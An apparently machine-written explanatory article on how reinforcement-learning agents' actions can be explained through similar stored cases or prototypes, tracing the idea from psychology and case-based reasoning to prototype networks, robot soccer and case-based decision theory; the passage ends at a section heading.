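# Case-based explanations of agent decisions

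## What does it mean to explain an action by a similar case?

A case-based explanation explains an AI system's action by pointing to a similar stored situation and the action that goes with it. *This State Looks Like That*, a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, summarizes this form of explanation as "this situation looks like that familiar one, so I'll act accordingly." A mechanic reasons similarly when a rattle reminds them of a car from last month that had a loose exhaust. Programs that solve new problems by retrieving and adapting solutions to similar old ones, a method called case-based reasoning, date back to the 1980s.

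Schank and Leake (1989) used the phrase "case-based explanation" for a program that explained odd events in stories by retrieving and revising old explanations. In current work on agents, the stored item is instead a situation, and the thing to explain is the agent's own action. The need for such explanations is clearest when a neural network controls a machine. MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a self-driving car that might brake for no visible reason and block an oncoming emergency vehicle. The person inside may have only moments to react.

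### A racing car brakes before a bend

Much of the research uses a simple simulated version of that car. In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a program drives a car around a track, which it sees from above as a 96-by-96-pixel colour image. At each moment it sets three numbers, for steering (from full left to full right), gas and braking. The car has powerful rear-wheel drive, and the documentation warns against accelerating and turning at the same time. Each run uses a new random track, so the program has to handle bends that are at best similar to those it has driven before.

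Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a left-hand bend. The program driving it is an agent, meaning a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The image the agent receives at one moment is the state, and the agent's rule for turning states into actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network with many numerical weights. It is called a black-box policy because nobody can tell from the weights why the car braked.

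Suppose a screen beside the track shows a second bend, with the caption "braking was right here". The bend is a case if it records one past situation, including what the agent did and perhaps how it turned out. It is a prototype if it represents a group of situations that call for similar behaviour, such as every tight left-hander taken at speed. A bend can be both, since a designer can choose one recorded bend to represent the whole group.

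Something also has to decide that the two bends are alike. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, because a small shift of the road changes thousands of values. Most systems therefore use the network's encoder, the part that turns a state into a shorter list of numbers, the latent representation. A similarity function then scores how close two such lists are. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), which retrieves stored advice for an agent's present state, uses cosine similarity:

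$$\cos(z_i, z_j) = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. For example, two bends with the representations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 50/(5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible score (real representations are much longer). Their straight-line distance is 5, so a system that scores by distance would not treat them as the same. Whether one bend "resembles" another therefore depends on the encoder and on the formula a designer picked.

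### Four claims in one sentence

"The car brakes because this bend resembles one where braking was right" sounds like a single statement. It contains four:

1. A stored situation exists.
2. The present situation resembles it.
3. A certain action, braking, belongs to the stored situation.
4. The resemblance led to the braking now.

Any of them can be false while the others hold.

Some systems that show a picture of a stored bend compute with a list of numbers that no real bend produced. The picture is only the nearest real image the designers could find for those numbers, so it does not prove that the stored bend exists.

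Resemblance is trickier, because the program may measure it differently from how the viewer judges it. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains a game-playing agent through prototypes and separates visual similarity from "scenario similarity". In Super Mario Bros., the trained program groups a hole in the ground with a green pipe. The two look nothing alike, but the character has to jump over both. A viewer who knows the game will probably accept the match, but others may find it baffling. Another problem is that a search for the nearest case always returns something, even when no stored case is close. For safety-critical uses, Dobravec and Žabkar (2026), in *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning*, want a person to approve actions in new or low-similarity situations.

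It is unclear what it means for braking to "belong" to the stored bend. The agent may have braked there, braking there may have turned out well, or somebody may have labelled the bend as a braking bend. One of these can be true without the others. Dobravec and Žabkar take their prototypes from the recorded driving of an already trained agent, and they concede that the prototypes are only as correct as that agent. If it braked too late at the stored bend, the new car will brake too late as well, even though the explanation accurately reports what the agent did before. Ragodos and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Seaquest, a submarine game. The expert agent fires at enemies before they enter the screen, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting at nothing. Firing does belong to those states, but the image doesn't show why.

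The causal claim makes the comparison an explanation. A program could retrieve a similar bend from an archive while the car brakes for an unrelated reason, and nobody watching could tell. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports a similar problem in a test with a real car. A driver at first believed that the car had stopped because it had accounted for a cyclist, but the stop concealed a planning problem. CW-Net, the system under test, explains through concepts rather than cases, but a stored scene of a cyclist and a waiting car would also have looked convincing at that moment.

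Some designs let a reader inspect the similarity between cases separately from the link between a case and an action. ProtoX multiplies the similarity to each prototype by the strength of that prototype's link to an action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest total. In one scene with Mario in front of a pipe, running right and jumping has the largest total, 27.8, and prototypes of a pipe, a hole and a brick to hit contribute to it. A reader who finds the total odd can ask whether it comes from the similarities or the links.

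### What the store may contain

People ordinarily read a case-based explanation as "I did this before, in a situation like this one". That reading can be literally true only if the stored case is a record of the agent's own past experience. *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2019) uses such records, kept in an episodic memory of the agent's earlier episodes, to explain in simple terms why the agent takes a particular action in a particular situation.

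A person may instead choose the example. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which wraps around a trained agent and forces its decisions through such examples. According to the code notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, they fixed the racing car's prototypes for turning right, turning left, accelerating and braking in advance, along with the weights that tie each prototype to the controls. An accurate explanation of the car's braking would therefore be "this bend looks like the picture its designers chose for braking". This explanation doesn't cite a memory, but it is still a good one, and arguably easier to follow because people picked the pictures for their clarity.

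Training may also produce the stored item. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, changed PW-Net so that nobody has to pick the examples. In their version, each prototype starts as the centre of a cluster of states, and training then adjusts it. The result is an abstract vector that may not correspond to any real bend. To give people something to look at, Borzillo and colleagues regularly replace the vectors with the latent representations of the nearest real states in the training data. Before that replacement, the explanation for the car's braking could be at most "this bend lies near a point that training linked to braking". Afterwards, the point corresponds to a real recorded bend, though an optimisation procedure selected it and nothing memorable need have happened there.

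Published descriptions often blur these differences. ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, learns prototypes that represent clusters of states, each with its own distribution of actions. The paper's lay summary calls these prototypes "representative examples of past experiences". A reader would naturally take that to mean events in the agent's history, but a learned prototype need not be one.

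The explanation "I did this before in a similar case" can be wrong even when the similar case is a real recording. The prototypes Dobravec and Žabkar use in the racing game are actual stretches of driving, each 100 time steps long. But the policy that brakes by comparing itself with those stretches is a second one, which they trained to imitate the driver that produced them, so only the original driver had done this before.

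### The same decision as a rule and as a map of pixels

A designer could instead explain the braking with a rule, such as "brake if the curve is sharp". The rule covers bends that nobody has driven yet, and if "sharp" is defined by a number, the rule also specifies which bends are too gentle to brake for. A stored bend shows only one situation, so the viewer has to guess which other bends it applies to.

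The word "sharp" is a problem because the car's state is an image, and no entry in it gives the curvature of the road. Someone has to extract that feature first. Ragodos and colleagues did this by hand for two games to compare ProtoX with VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate an agent. With a depth limit of ten, the trees had thousands of nodes, which makes them readable only in principle, and they matched the agent's action in 45% of test states in Pong and 31% in Seaquest. ProtoX, working from the images, matched 95% and 96%. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports a similarly poor result for VIPER on a two-legged walking task, where its tree earned an average reward of −92 and the original agent earned 312. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a prototype method, and they test only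 one way of obtaining trees. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists a dozen works that learn rule-shaped policies directly, without imitating a black box. Still, images are an obstacle for rules, which need named features that cases can do without.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the decision. For the car, it would be a heat map over the image, perhaps highlighting the inside edge of the bend. Ragodos and colleagues object that such maps show only where an agent "looks", not why it takes the action. The objection seems fair for the bend, because the same highlighted edge could accompany braking, steering or even accelerating, whereas a stored example of a bend includes the action taken.

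But unlike the map, the case doesn't mark which parts of the image mattered. The stored image shows a curve, some grass, the car's position, and a row of indicators along the bottom for speed, steering and so on. A reader can't tell from it whether the match rested on the shape of the road or on the speed indicator.

The two forms can be combined, which helps when a match is puzzling on its own. Ragodos and colleagues deliberately trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and so always dies at the first enemy. ProtoX, fitted to recordings of this agent, matched the fatal moment to a scene from the start of the game, where the way is clear and running right is harmless. The researchers then masked the stored scene patch by patch and measured how much each patch changed the similarity score. Only the sky seemed to matter. They concluded that the agent attends only to the sky. This goes further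 than the test supports, because the masking probes ProtoX's similarity function, and ProtoX is a separate program that imitates the agent.

### Terms for judging an explanation

That gap between an agent and a program that imitates it is behind much of the field's vocabulary.

An explanation is built-in if the agent uses its parts to compute the action. Such explanations are also called "pre hoc" or "interpretable by design". The car's explanation is built-in if the similarity between its current situation and the stored bend is part of the sum used to set the brake.

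A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the agent has made its decision. If the network sets the brake and another program then searches an archive for a similar bend, the stored bend it finds is a post hoc explanation.

A local explanation covers one action in one situation. "It braked here because of that bend" is local.

A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across situations. The car's full set of prototypes, with the control each one favours, would be a partial global explanation.

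Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation gives the actual cause of a decision. If a car braked because of the sky, an explanation based on a curve in the road is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

Fidelity is how closely an imitating policy reproduces the actions of the policy it imitates. For example, a copy has high fidelity if it brakes at 95 of every 100 moments when the original brakes, and never brakes when the original doesn't.

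Researchers use these labels inconsistently, and Saulières notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy. Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design", while Vamshi and Yang call it "post-hoc", probably because some people use "post hoc" for anything researchers add after the agent has finished learning. PW-Net is added after that point, but its prototypes then compute the action, so it counts as built-in under the definition above.

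Fidelity and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse, and a high value of one does not guarantee the other. In the Pong test, Ragodos and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network, without prototypes, to copy the same agent. It matched the agent's actions 95% of the time, the same as ProtoX. The two computations are quite different, so we can't tell from the score which of them, if either, works the way the agent does. A model's prototypes can also determine its own actions even when it copies the agent less closely. In the racing game, the prototypes in Borzillo and colleagues' version of PW-Net set the brake when that model drives, and it earned about the same reward as the original PW-Net (219.35 against 218.57). But the mean squared error of its actions, measured against the agent that both copy, was 0.44, compared with 0.06 for the original.

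## Where does the idea come from?

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people recognize a new thing as a bird or a chair by comparing it with a summary of the category or with particular birds and chairs they remember. Today's agents use both methods. The summaries are called "prototypes" and the memories are called "cases".

### Prototypes and exemplars

Eleanor Rosch's experiments found that people agree strongly about which members of a category are good examples, even when they disagree about where the category ends. People also confirm the membership of good examples faster, and young children learn those first. These findings made it hard to believe the traditional view that a category has a definition and everything that meets it belongs equally. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch calls the clearest cases of a category its prototypes. They have the most attributes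 in common with other members and the fewest with members of rival categories. In one of her examples, a sentence about twenty or so birds perching on telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ludicrous.

A tight left-hand bend that a designer picks to represent braking is roughly a prototype in this sense. But Rosch warned against inferring a mechanism from her findings. She considered "the prototype" a convenient fiction, shorthand for people's judgements of how typical things are. People could make those judgements by counting attributes, or by storing many examples and comparing new things with them. So her experiments are not evidence that a neural network with one stored prototype per group reasons the way people do.

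Other psychologists, Posner and Keele, did propose a mechanism in 1968. They suggested that people form an impression of a category's central tendency and judge new items by how close they are to it. Medin and Schaffer review the main evidence in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). After practice at sorting patterns, people classify a category's central pattern, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised on. Some days later, they have forgotten more about the practice patterns than about the central one. They seem to have formed a summary of the category that lasted longer in memory than the examples.

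Medin and Schaffer argued that people don't need the summary. In their theory, people keep information about individual examples, called exemplars, and a new item brings back the ones that resemble it. The probability of putting item $x$ in category $A$ is its total similarity to the stored members of $A$, divided by its total similarity to everything stored:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{k} s(x,k)}$$

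Each similarity $s$ is the product of the similarities on each feature and lies between 0 and 1. A single serious mismatch can therefore outweigh any number of matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but we don't classify it as a person because it isn't alive.

The two theories can give different answers. Suppose a bend has four yes-or-no features, and each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.2. A new bend differs from one stored braking bend in one feature and from another in three. It differs from each of two stored accelerating bends in two features. If a program averages each pair and adds up the differences feature by feature, the new bend is two features away from both averages, so the result is a tie. With exemplars, braking is more likely because one close match adds more similarity than two moderate ones. The braking bends contribute 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208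 and the accelerating bends 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which gives braking a probability of 0.208/0.288, or about 72%.

Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric forms and drawings of faces. Their theory fitted the results consistently better than theories in which each feature contributes independently, including the prototype theory of the time. A prototype theory with a different similarity rule might have done better.

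Medin and Schaffer also allowed for the possibility that people store inaccurate copies. Someone who thinks colour decides the category may remember little about shape. An agent's encoder creates a similar problem, since a feature it leaves out of the latent representation can't affect which stored bend is most similar.

Robert Nosofsky developed the theory into the generalized context model. According to *Robert M. Nosofsky's home page*, it formalizes the idea that people store numerous individual examples and classify objects by their similarity to them. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

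$$s_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}$$

If the distance is the sum of the differences on each feature, this formula gives the multiplication rule, because $e^{-(d_1+d_2)} = e^{-d_1}e^{-d_2}$. Anyone who builds an agent that compares latent representations by distance must also choose how quickly similarity should fall as distance grows.

### Programs that remember

Roger Schank's group at Yale started from a different problem, which was how a program could understand stories. Their early programs relied on scripts, or standard sequences of events such as waiting for a table, sitting down and ordering. Each script was separate, which limited what a program could learn. If a doctor's office refuses a credit card, a person will expect the dentist to refuse it too. A program with one script for doctors and another for dentists would have to learn this twice.

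Schank's theory of dynamic memory (1982) dealt with this by building event sequences out of shared parts, so that both visits use the same scene for paying. The theory also holds that when an expectation fails, memory stores the episode at the point of failure, and a later failure at the same point brings it back. Schank and Leake illustrate this with ALFRED, a program that read arguments about economics. It accepted that $55 billion of credit-card debt was a significant amount, then learned that total credit was far larger. Later it read that a petrol tax would save 100,000 gallons a day, a surprisingly large effect for a small tax. Although credit cards and petrol have little in common, the same rule of thumb had failed in both cases, so the second failure brought back the first, and comparing the two could suggest that sizes are relative.

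Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the field's roots to Roger Schank's work and name Janet Kolodner's CYRUS as the first system that might count as a case-based reasoner. Kolodner, a member of Schank's group, built it to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Several later programs used its model of memory, including Kristian Hammond's recipe planner, CHEF.

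CHEF is closer to an agent because it had to decide what to do. It stored whole plans and made new ones by retrieving an old plan and changing it. According to Schank and Leake, CHEF filed a successful plan under the goals it satisfied and the problems it avoided, and a failed plan under the features that predicted the failure. Suppose a stir-fry comes out soggy because one ingredient releases water. CHEF would file the failure under that kind of ingredient, so that the next request for a similar dish would retrieve the warning before cooking starts. To file the failure correctly, CHEF had to work out why the dish had failed, and it did this from scratch, using causal rules rather than past cases.

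Aamodt and Plaza describe a second line of work, by Bruce Porter's group at the University of Texas, on how programs learn concepts. In what they call exemplar-based reasoning, a program assigns a new case the category of the most similar past case. This work brought the idea that a concept is the set of its examples into the same field as Schank's theory of reminding. In law, Edwina Rissland's group used precedents to build arguments for both sides of a dispute. In 1994 Aamodt and Plaza described the method these groups shared as a cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining cases.

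### Explaining a racehorse's death

Schank and Leake applied case-based reasoning to explanation in a program named after the racehorse Swale. Swale was the best three-year-old of 1984 until he died in his stall a few days after a major victory, and nobody discovered the cause.

The SWALE program stored an outline of a racehorse's life, with a few years of racing, a few years at stud, and then death. A death during the racing years didn't fit, so the program classified it as premature and searched its library of explanation patterns. Each pattern holds an old explanation as a network of beliefs that shows why the event might have been expected.

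The program first searched for explanations of premature animal deaths. It found that animals sometimes get run over, but rejected this explanation because people supervise a champion racehorse like Swale too carefully. It then looked for differences between Swale and other racehorses, and found his exceptional physical condition. Searching for death together with good condition, it retrieved the explanation for the death of Jim Fixx, a runner whose exertion had overtaxed a hereditary heart defect.

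That explanation depended on jogging, which horses don't do. SWALE had rules for repairing such mismatches, and one of them replaced jogging with racing, another activity with the same effect. The new explanation was that racing had overtaxed a defect in Swale's heart. The program accepted this explanation, compared it with the original, and stored a more general version in which any physical exertion can overtax a heart defect. That version could later help explain the early death of a plough horse.

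SWALE also produced less sensible explanations. It used the rock singer Janis Joplin's overdose to suggest that a trainer had given Swale performance-enhancing drugs, and also that Swale had taken drugs to escape the pressure of being a superstar. A resemblance was not enough, so the program checked whether each candidate explanation addressed the anomaly, was consistent with the program's existing knowledge, and had enough detail to be useful.

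Jim Fixx's case supplied a hypothesis about Swale's death, but Fixx plays no part in the finished explanation, which had to be justified by its own causal links. If a vet had found that Swale's heart was healthy, the explanation would have been wrong, however closely Swale resembled Fixx.

By contrast, when a car brakes because a bend resembles a stored one, the stored bend stays in the explanation. SWALE could also have given this kind of explanation. "The heart-defect hypothesis came from the Fixx case" correctly describes how the program reached its conclusion, and would still be true if Swale had died of something else. But Schank and Leake wanted to explain the horse's death, and how the program reached its answer mattered to them as a means of doing that.

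### The case as the explanation

Programs of this period could in principle have justified their answers by showing the cases they had used, and some early work took steps toward this. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, a survey of how case-based systems explain themselves, Gates and Leake cite 1983 work by Kolodner that explained a retrieval by showing how the program had transformed a question until it found a memory.

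Explaining a system's own output became a distinct research aim in the early 2000s. In 2003 Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey ran what Gates and Leake believe was the first study to test past cases as explanations with human participants. They gave 37 people predictions of blood alcohol levels with no explanation, with a rule, or with the case behind the prediction, and asked how convincing each was. The participants preferred the case. That result encouraged researchers, though a convincing explanation doesn't necessarily help people understand the system better.

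Sørmo and Cassens (2004), in *Explanation Goals in Case-Based Reasoning*, argued that a good explanation depends on what the user wants from it, and used this idea to identify when showing the case alone is not enough. A year later, they and Agnar Aamodt listed five explanation goals, which *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) restates. Transparency means showing how the system reached an answer, and justification means showing why the answer is good. Relevance means explaining why the system asks a question, conceptualisation means explaining what the system's terms mean, and learning means helping the user find out about the subject.

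Kofod-Petersen and colleagues show how transparency and justification worked in CREEK, a system they used to recognize situations on a hospital ward. For transparency, CREEK displayed the links between the present situation and a stored one. Both involved the same nurse and the same roles, at 10:02 and 10:40. For justification, a user could look up why the two times counted as close. The system scored them as 95% similar, given the range of times it knew about. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues concede that CREEK stored times as whole numbers, so 10:59 and 11:00 would be 41 units apart. A user might notice this flaw by inspecting the similarity, but not from seeing the matching case alone.

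Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning*, surveyed the work that followed. They reviewed 261 documents, kept 52, and arranged the approaches into a taxonomy with four main areas:

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Definition | The goal of an explanation and the kind of question it answers |
| Model-agnostic | Methods that can work without a model of the subject, such as showing the nearest case |
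| Model-based | Methods that add knowledge of the subject, as CREEK does |
| Visualization | Presentation as text, graphs or plots |

The areas overlap, since any method needs some form of presentation. A breast cancer system by Lamy and colleagues plots earlier cases around the new one, with the most similar closest. Coloured boxes show which attributes the cases share, and the doctor still chooses the treatment.

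Schoenborn and colleagues found a small rise in publications around the time of the 2003 study and a much larger one from 2018, when interest in explaining AI grew generally. They searched only the previous twenty years, so their count excludes earlier work. They also write that case-based reasoning researchers considered explainability from early on, citing Schank's explanation patterns as support. This makes the history look more continuous than it was, because those patterns explained events in stories.

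The survey also separates case-based systems that explain their own output from methods that use cases to explain another system, and it reserves the term "case-based explanation" for those methods. Not everyone uses the term this way, and its meaning is still debated. Jonathan Dodge argued in 2022 that case-based explanations are a bad idea for a system that doesn't itself work by finding nearest neighbours or something similar. Leake (2022), who had written SWALE's main program, replied that this raises the question of what "case-based explanation" means.

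### Prototypes inside a neural network

An ordinary neural network doesn't meet Dodge's condition, because it keeps no cases to compare with. Li, Liu and colleagues had already designed one that came close to meeting it, in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning Through Prototypes* (2017). Their network classifies images such as handwritten digits. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, and the network measures its distance from each of a small set of prototypes, which are lists of the same length. A final layer weighs these distances to choose the digit. Training adjusts the encoder, prototypes and weights together. It also pulls each prototype towards some training image and each training image towards some prototype.

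A decoder turns a prototype's numbers back into a picture so that people can see it. The picture may look like a handwritten 7 that nobody ever wrote. In psychological terms, the prototype is closer to Posner and Keele's central tendency than to a remembered example.

Schoenborn and colleagues list this network among methods that use cases to explain other systems. That seems wrong, since the network uses the distances to the prototypes to choose its answer. The paper on the network is subtitled "A Neural Network that Explains Its Predictions".

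Two years later, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019). It compares parts of an image with parts of training images. For example, it can classify a bird because its head looks like one training bird's head and its wing looks like another's. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to score each species. Later critics asked whether people see the same likenesses. ProtoPNet needs no decoder. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the latent representation of the most similar patch from a training image of the same species, so the picture beside the explanation comes from a real photograph. The prototype still stands for a group, as in prototype theory, but it is now also an individual example.

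Agent researchers adopted most of ProtoPNet's design. ProtoX scores actions, such as making Mario jump, with the same kind of weighted sum that ProtoPNet uses to score species. Borzillo and colleagues replace abstract vectors with the nearest real states, following ProtoPNet's replacement step. The title *This State Looks Like That* echoes the title of the ProtoPNet paper, *This Looks Like That*.

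PW-Net also has personal links to the earlier research. Julie Shah, a co-author of PW-Net, had worked with Been Kim and Cynthia Rudin on a model that explained clusters of data through real examples, and Rudin later co-authored both the digit network and ProtoPNet. Eoin Kenny, PW-Net's first author, had published on case-based explanation with Mark Keane. Aamodt and Plaza had included Keane's early work on analogy in Dublin in their history.

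Every photograph used to train a bird classifier is labelled with the correct species. A recorded bend has no label for the correct action, so agent researchers have to decide where the link between a prototype and an action comes from.

ProtoPNet and its descendants also left out adaptation, which had been central to CHEF and SWALE. Aamodt and Plaza regard the ability to modify an old solution as typical of case-based reasoning, and by that standard they are closer to exemplar-based classification. If a driving agent met a bend tighter than the one in its stored case, a program built like CHEF would retrieve the old plan and change it, perhaps to brake earlier. A prototype network has no separate step for this and can only blend the actions linked to its prototypes, weighted by each prototype's similarity to the current bend.

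## How does an agent with a memory of cases choose and explain an action?

An agent with a memory of cases can adapt an old action, so an explanation of its behaviour has to cover how the old case resembles the current situation and how the agent changed the action. In Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, the agent retrieves similar cases, reuses them to propose an action, revises the proposal if it turns out badly, and retains the experience for later.

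A team of robot footballers shows what an explanation can and cannot report about this cycle. *A Case-Based Approach for Action Selection and Coordination in Robot Soccer Gameplays* (Ros, Arcos and colleagues, 2008) describes Sony AIBO robot dogs programmed for RoboCup, a robot football competition. The dogs play without human control on a field 6 metres long and 4 metres wide, and they can send each other messages.

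Each case in this system contains a situation, a play and a scope. The situation gives the positions of the ball and the relevant robots, and which goal the team defends. The play lists actions for each robot. In one example, the first robot gets the ball and passes it, the second waits for the pass and kicks the ball forward, and a third walks to a given point. The scope is a set of ellipses, one around the ball and one around each opponent. The ellipses mark how far the ball and opponents can be from their stored positions before the case stops applying.

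### Retrieving a play

The system dismisses any case whose ball ellipse doesn't contain the ball's present position. For the rest, it computes a similarity from the ball alone:

$$\text{sim} = \exp\left(-\left[\left(\frac{x_p-x_c}{\tau_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y_p-y_c}{\tau_y}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

Here $(x_p, y_p)$ is the ball's current position, $(x_c, y_c)$ is its position in the case, and $\tau_x$ and $\tau_y$ are the half-widths of the ellipse. One stored case, in which a robot gets the ball and kicks it to the right, has half-widths of 609 and 406 millimetres. If the ball is now 300 millimetres further along the field and 200 millimetres further across it than in the case, the similarity is about 0.62, compared with 0.37 at the edge of the ellipse.

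The dogs' own positions don't count toward this score, because the dogs can walk to better ones. The system adds up how far they would have to walk and rules out long walks, since the game would have changed by the time they arrived. It also checks whether the opponents' positions make the play unworkable. An explanation that mentioned only the ball would be incomplete, since a case that matched the ball's position more closely might have been ruled out because one dog was too far away.

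An agent may also have to act before it has finished searching its cases. *Real-time Retrieval for Case-Based Reasoning in Interactive Multiagent-Based Simulations* (De Loor, Bénard and Chevaillier, 2011) describes simulated footballers used to train coaches and referees. Each player checks what it perceives in an order that experts have set, starting with who has the ball. When the simulator requires a decision, the player acts on the best match it has found so far. It could accurately explain that it used the best match found in the time available, but the claim that this was the most similar case might be false.

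The simulated players' decisions are easier to explain than those of an agent that compares images. Their cases consist of named perceptions, such as "a teammate is marked", and experts give each perception a weight. The explanation can therefore list the perceptions that matched and how much each one counted.

### Changing the old action

Aamodt and Plaza describe two ways of adapting an old solution. An agent can alter the solution, as the recipe planner CHEF did, or repeat the method that produced it, for example by recalculating a car's braking distance from its current speed. The second way requires a case that contains the reasoning behind the action, which the agent can also use in its explanation.

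The robot dogs alter the old solution to fit the ball's current position. Their cases give each dog's position relative to the ball, so if the ball is half a metre further up the field than in the case, the receiver's position also moves up half a metre. The system also stores mirror images of every case, so a case in which a dog kicks right yields another in which it kicks left on the opposite side of the field. When a dog kicks left, the "similar situation" the kick is based on may be a reflection of a recorded one and may never have occurred. A good explanation would mention the reflection and the shift.

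Once the dogs have walked to their places, the field looks more like the stored case than it did when the system chose that case. A spectator who compared the two then would overestimate how closely the case had matched the field. The explanation should therefore use the positions from when the system chose the case.

Ros and Veloso (2007) describe a version in which only certain robot dogs, the "retrievers", search the case library. They choose a case and tell the other dogs, and then all of them carry it out together. If a dog that isn't a retriever walks to the left, its immediate reason is the message it received. "This resembles a stored situation" is true of the team's decision, but that dog didn't make the comparison itself.

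In a football test with two robots, Ros and Veloso found that the case-based method produced far more passes than the approach they compared it to. Ros and colleagues later put two attackers against a moving defender and goalkeeper, and their case-based team generally did better than a team that only reacted to the present situation. Neither test measured whether people understood the robots better.

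### Checking and storing the result

The third step, revision, usually can't help explain the present action, because the agent learns whether the action worked only after taking it. But the explanation can report whether anyone checked how the action in the earlier case turned out. Aamodt and Plaza point out that the result of a medical treatment may take months to appear. The system can store the case before then, as long as it marks the case as not yet evaluated. A doctor would want to see that mark next to any recommendation based on the case.

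The robot dogs' cases contain a situation, a play and a scope, but no result. A dog could report at most that "this is our play for this situation", and couldn't add that the play had ever led to a goal. Not all the cases are memories, because Ros and colleagues began with a case base that an earlier procedure had learned, then added more complex cases by hand.

Past actions are harder to explain for agents that do retain their experience, because their memory keeps changing. In some of the systems Aamodt and Plaza describe, the similarity measure changes too, because a success strengthens the link between a feature and a case and a failure weakens it. A delivery robot of this kind might match a corridor to one case on Monday and to a different case on Friday. To explain Monday's action on Friday, it would need a record of the cases and link strengths it had on Monday.

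### Adding up good and bad outcomes

Once a case includes an outcome, an agent can weigh several cases against each other. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rule for this as a theory of how people decide under uncertainty. Each case consists of a problem $q$, an act $a$ and a result $r$. To score an act in a new problem $p$, the decision-maker takes every past case of that act, multiplies its similarity to the new problem by the value of its result, and adds up the products:

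$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

$M$ is the memory, $s$ the similarity function and $u$ the value of a result. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest score.

Suppose a robot meets a blocked corridor and has three relevant cases:

| Case | What the robot did | Similarity | Outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waited | 0.9 | +2 | +1.8 |
| 2 | Took a detour | 0.6 | +5 | +3.0 |
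| 3 | Waited | 0.5 | −4 | −2.0 |

Waiting scores 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and the detour scores 3.0, so the robot takes the detour. But in the most similar case, the robot waited and it worked. A screen that showed only that case would give a reason for waiting, not for the detour. A screen that showed only case 2 would match the action, but it would leave out that the robot had also considered waiting and found a mixed record. An accurate explanation would be: "A detour worked well in a fairly similar corridor. Waiting worked in the most similar one but went badly in another, and the two results roughly cancel out."

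Deleting one case at a time doesn't show which cases mattered, because the robot takes the detour every time. Without case 1, waiting scores −2.0. Without case 3, waiting scores 1.8, which is still less than the detour's 3.0. Without case 2, the robot has no memory of a detour, and the theory gives an untried act a score of zero, which still beats the −0.2 for waiting. The robot waits only when cases 2 and 3 are deleted together.

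Scoring untried actions at zero can make explanations odd. Suppose the detour is closed and the only alternative to waiting is to turn back, which the robot has never done. Turning back scores zero and waiting scores −0.2, so the robot turns back. It has no past case of turning back to cite, so it must explain the choice by its experience of waiting, which is slightly worse than neutral.

The robot's designer has to choose the neutral point, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) call the aspiration level in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*. They note that moving it can change the decision. If the designer measured the same results from a point five units lower, the three outcomes would be 7, 10 and 1. Waiting would then score 6.8 and the detour 6.0, even though nothing about the corridors has changed. Waiting gains more from the shift because it has more cases. An explanation that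 lists the similarities and outcomes but not the neutral point would omit something the decision depended on.

The aspiration level also affects what the agent learns. In *Case-Based Optimization* (1996), Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that a decision-maker who has found acts that reach the aspiration level will choose only among those acts and won't experiment with others. If the detour keeps working, the robot will keep taking it, and "It worked before" will be a true explanation each time. But the robot will never learn whether turning back would be quicker.

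The theory assumes that if two histories each favour the detour over waiting, the combined history does too. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that this fails in some reasonable examples, and they don't present it as a requirement of rationality. They also infer similarity from behaviour. In principle, one could ask which acts a person would prefer after various imagined histories, then work out the similarity function that fits the answers. The sum therefore describes the person's choices, though the person may never have calculated it. A robot programmed with the rule does calculate it, and can display every product in the table as a step in the calculation.

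Most real actions are at least slightly new. A car that has braked at 30% of full force may never have braked at exactly 32%, so the basic rule would give braking at 32% a score of zero. The 1997 paper deals with this by measuring similarity between pairs of problem and act. Its example is a woman who has never lived in the house she is considering but once owned another in the same neighbourhood. The car's explanation for braking at 32% could then be that "braking at 30% worked at a similar bend".

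### Episodic control

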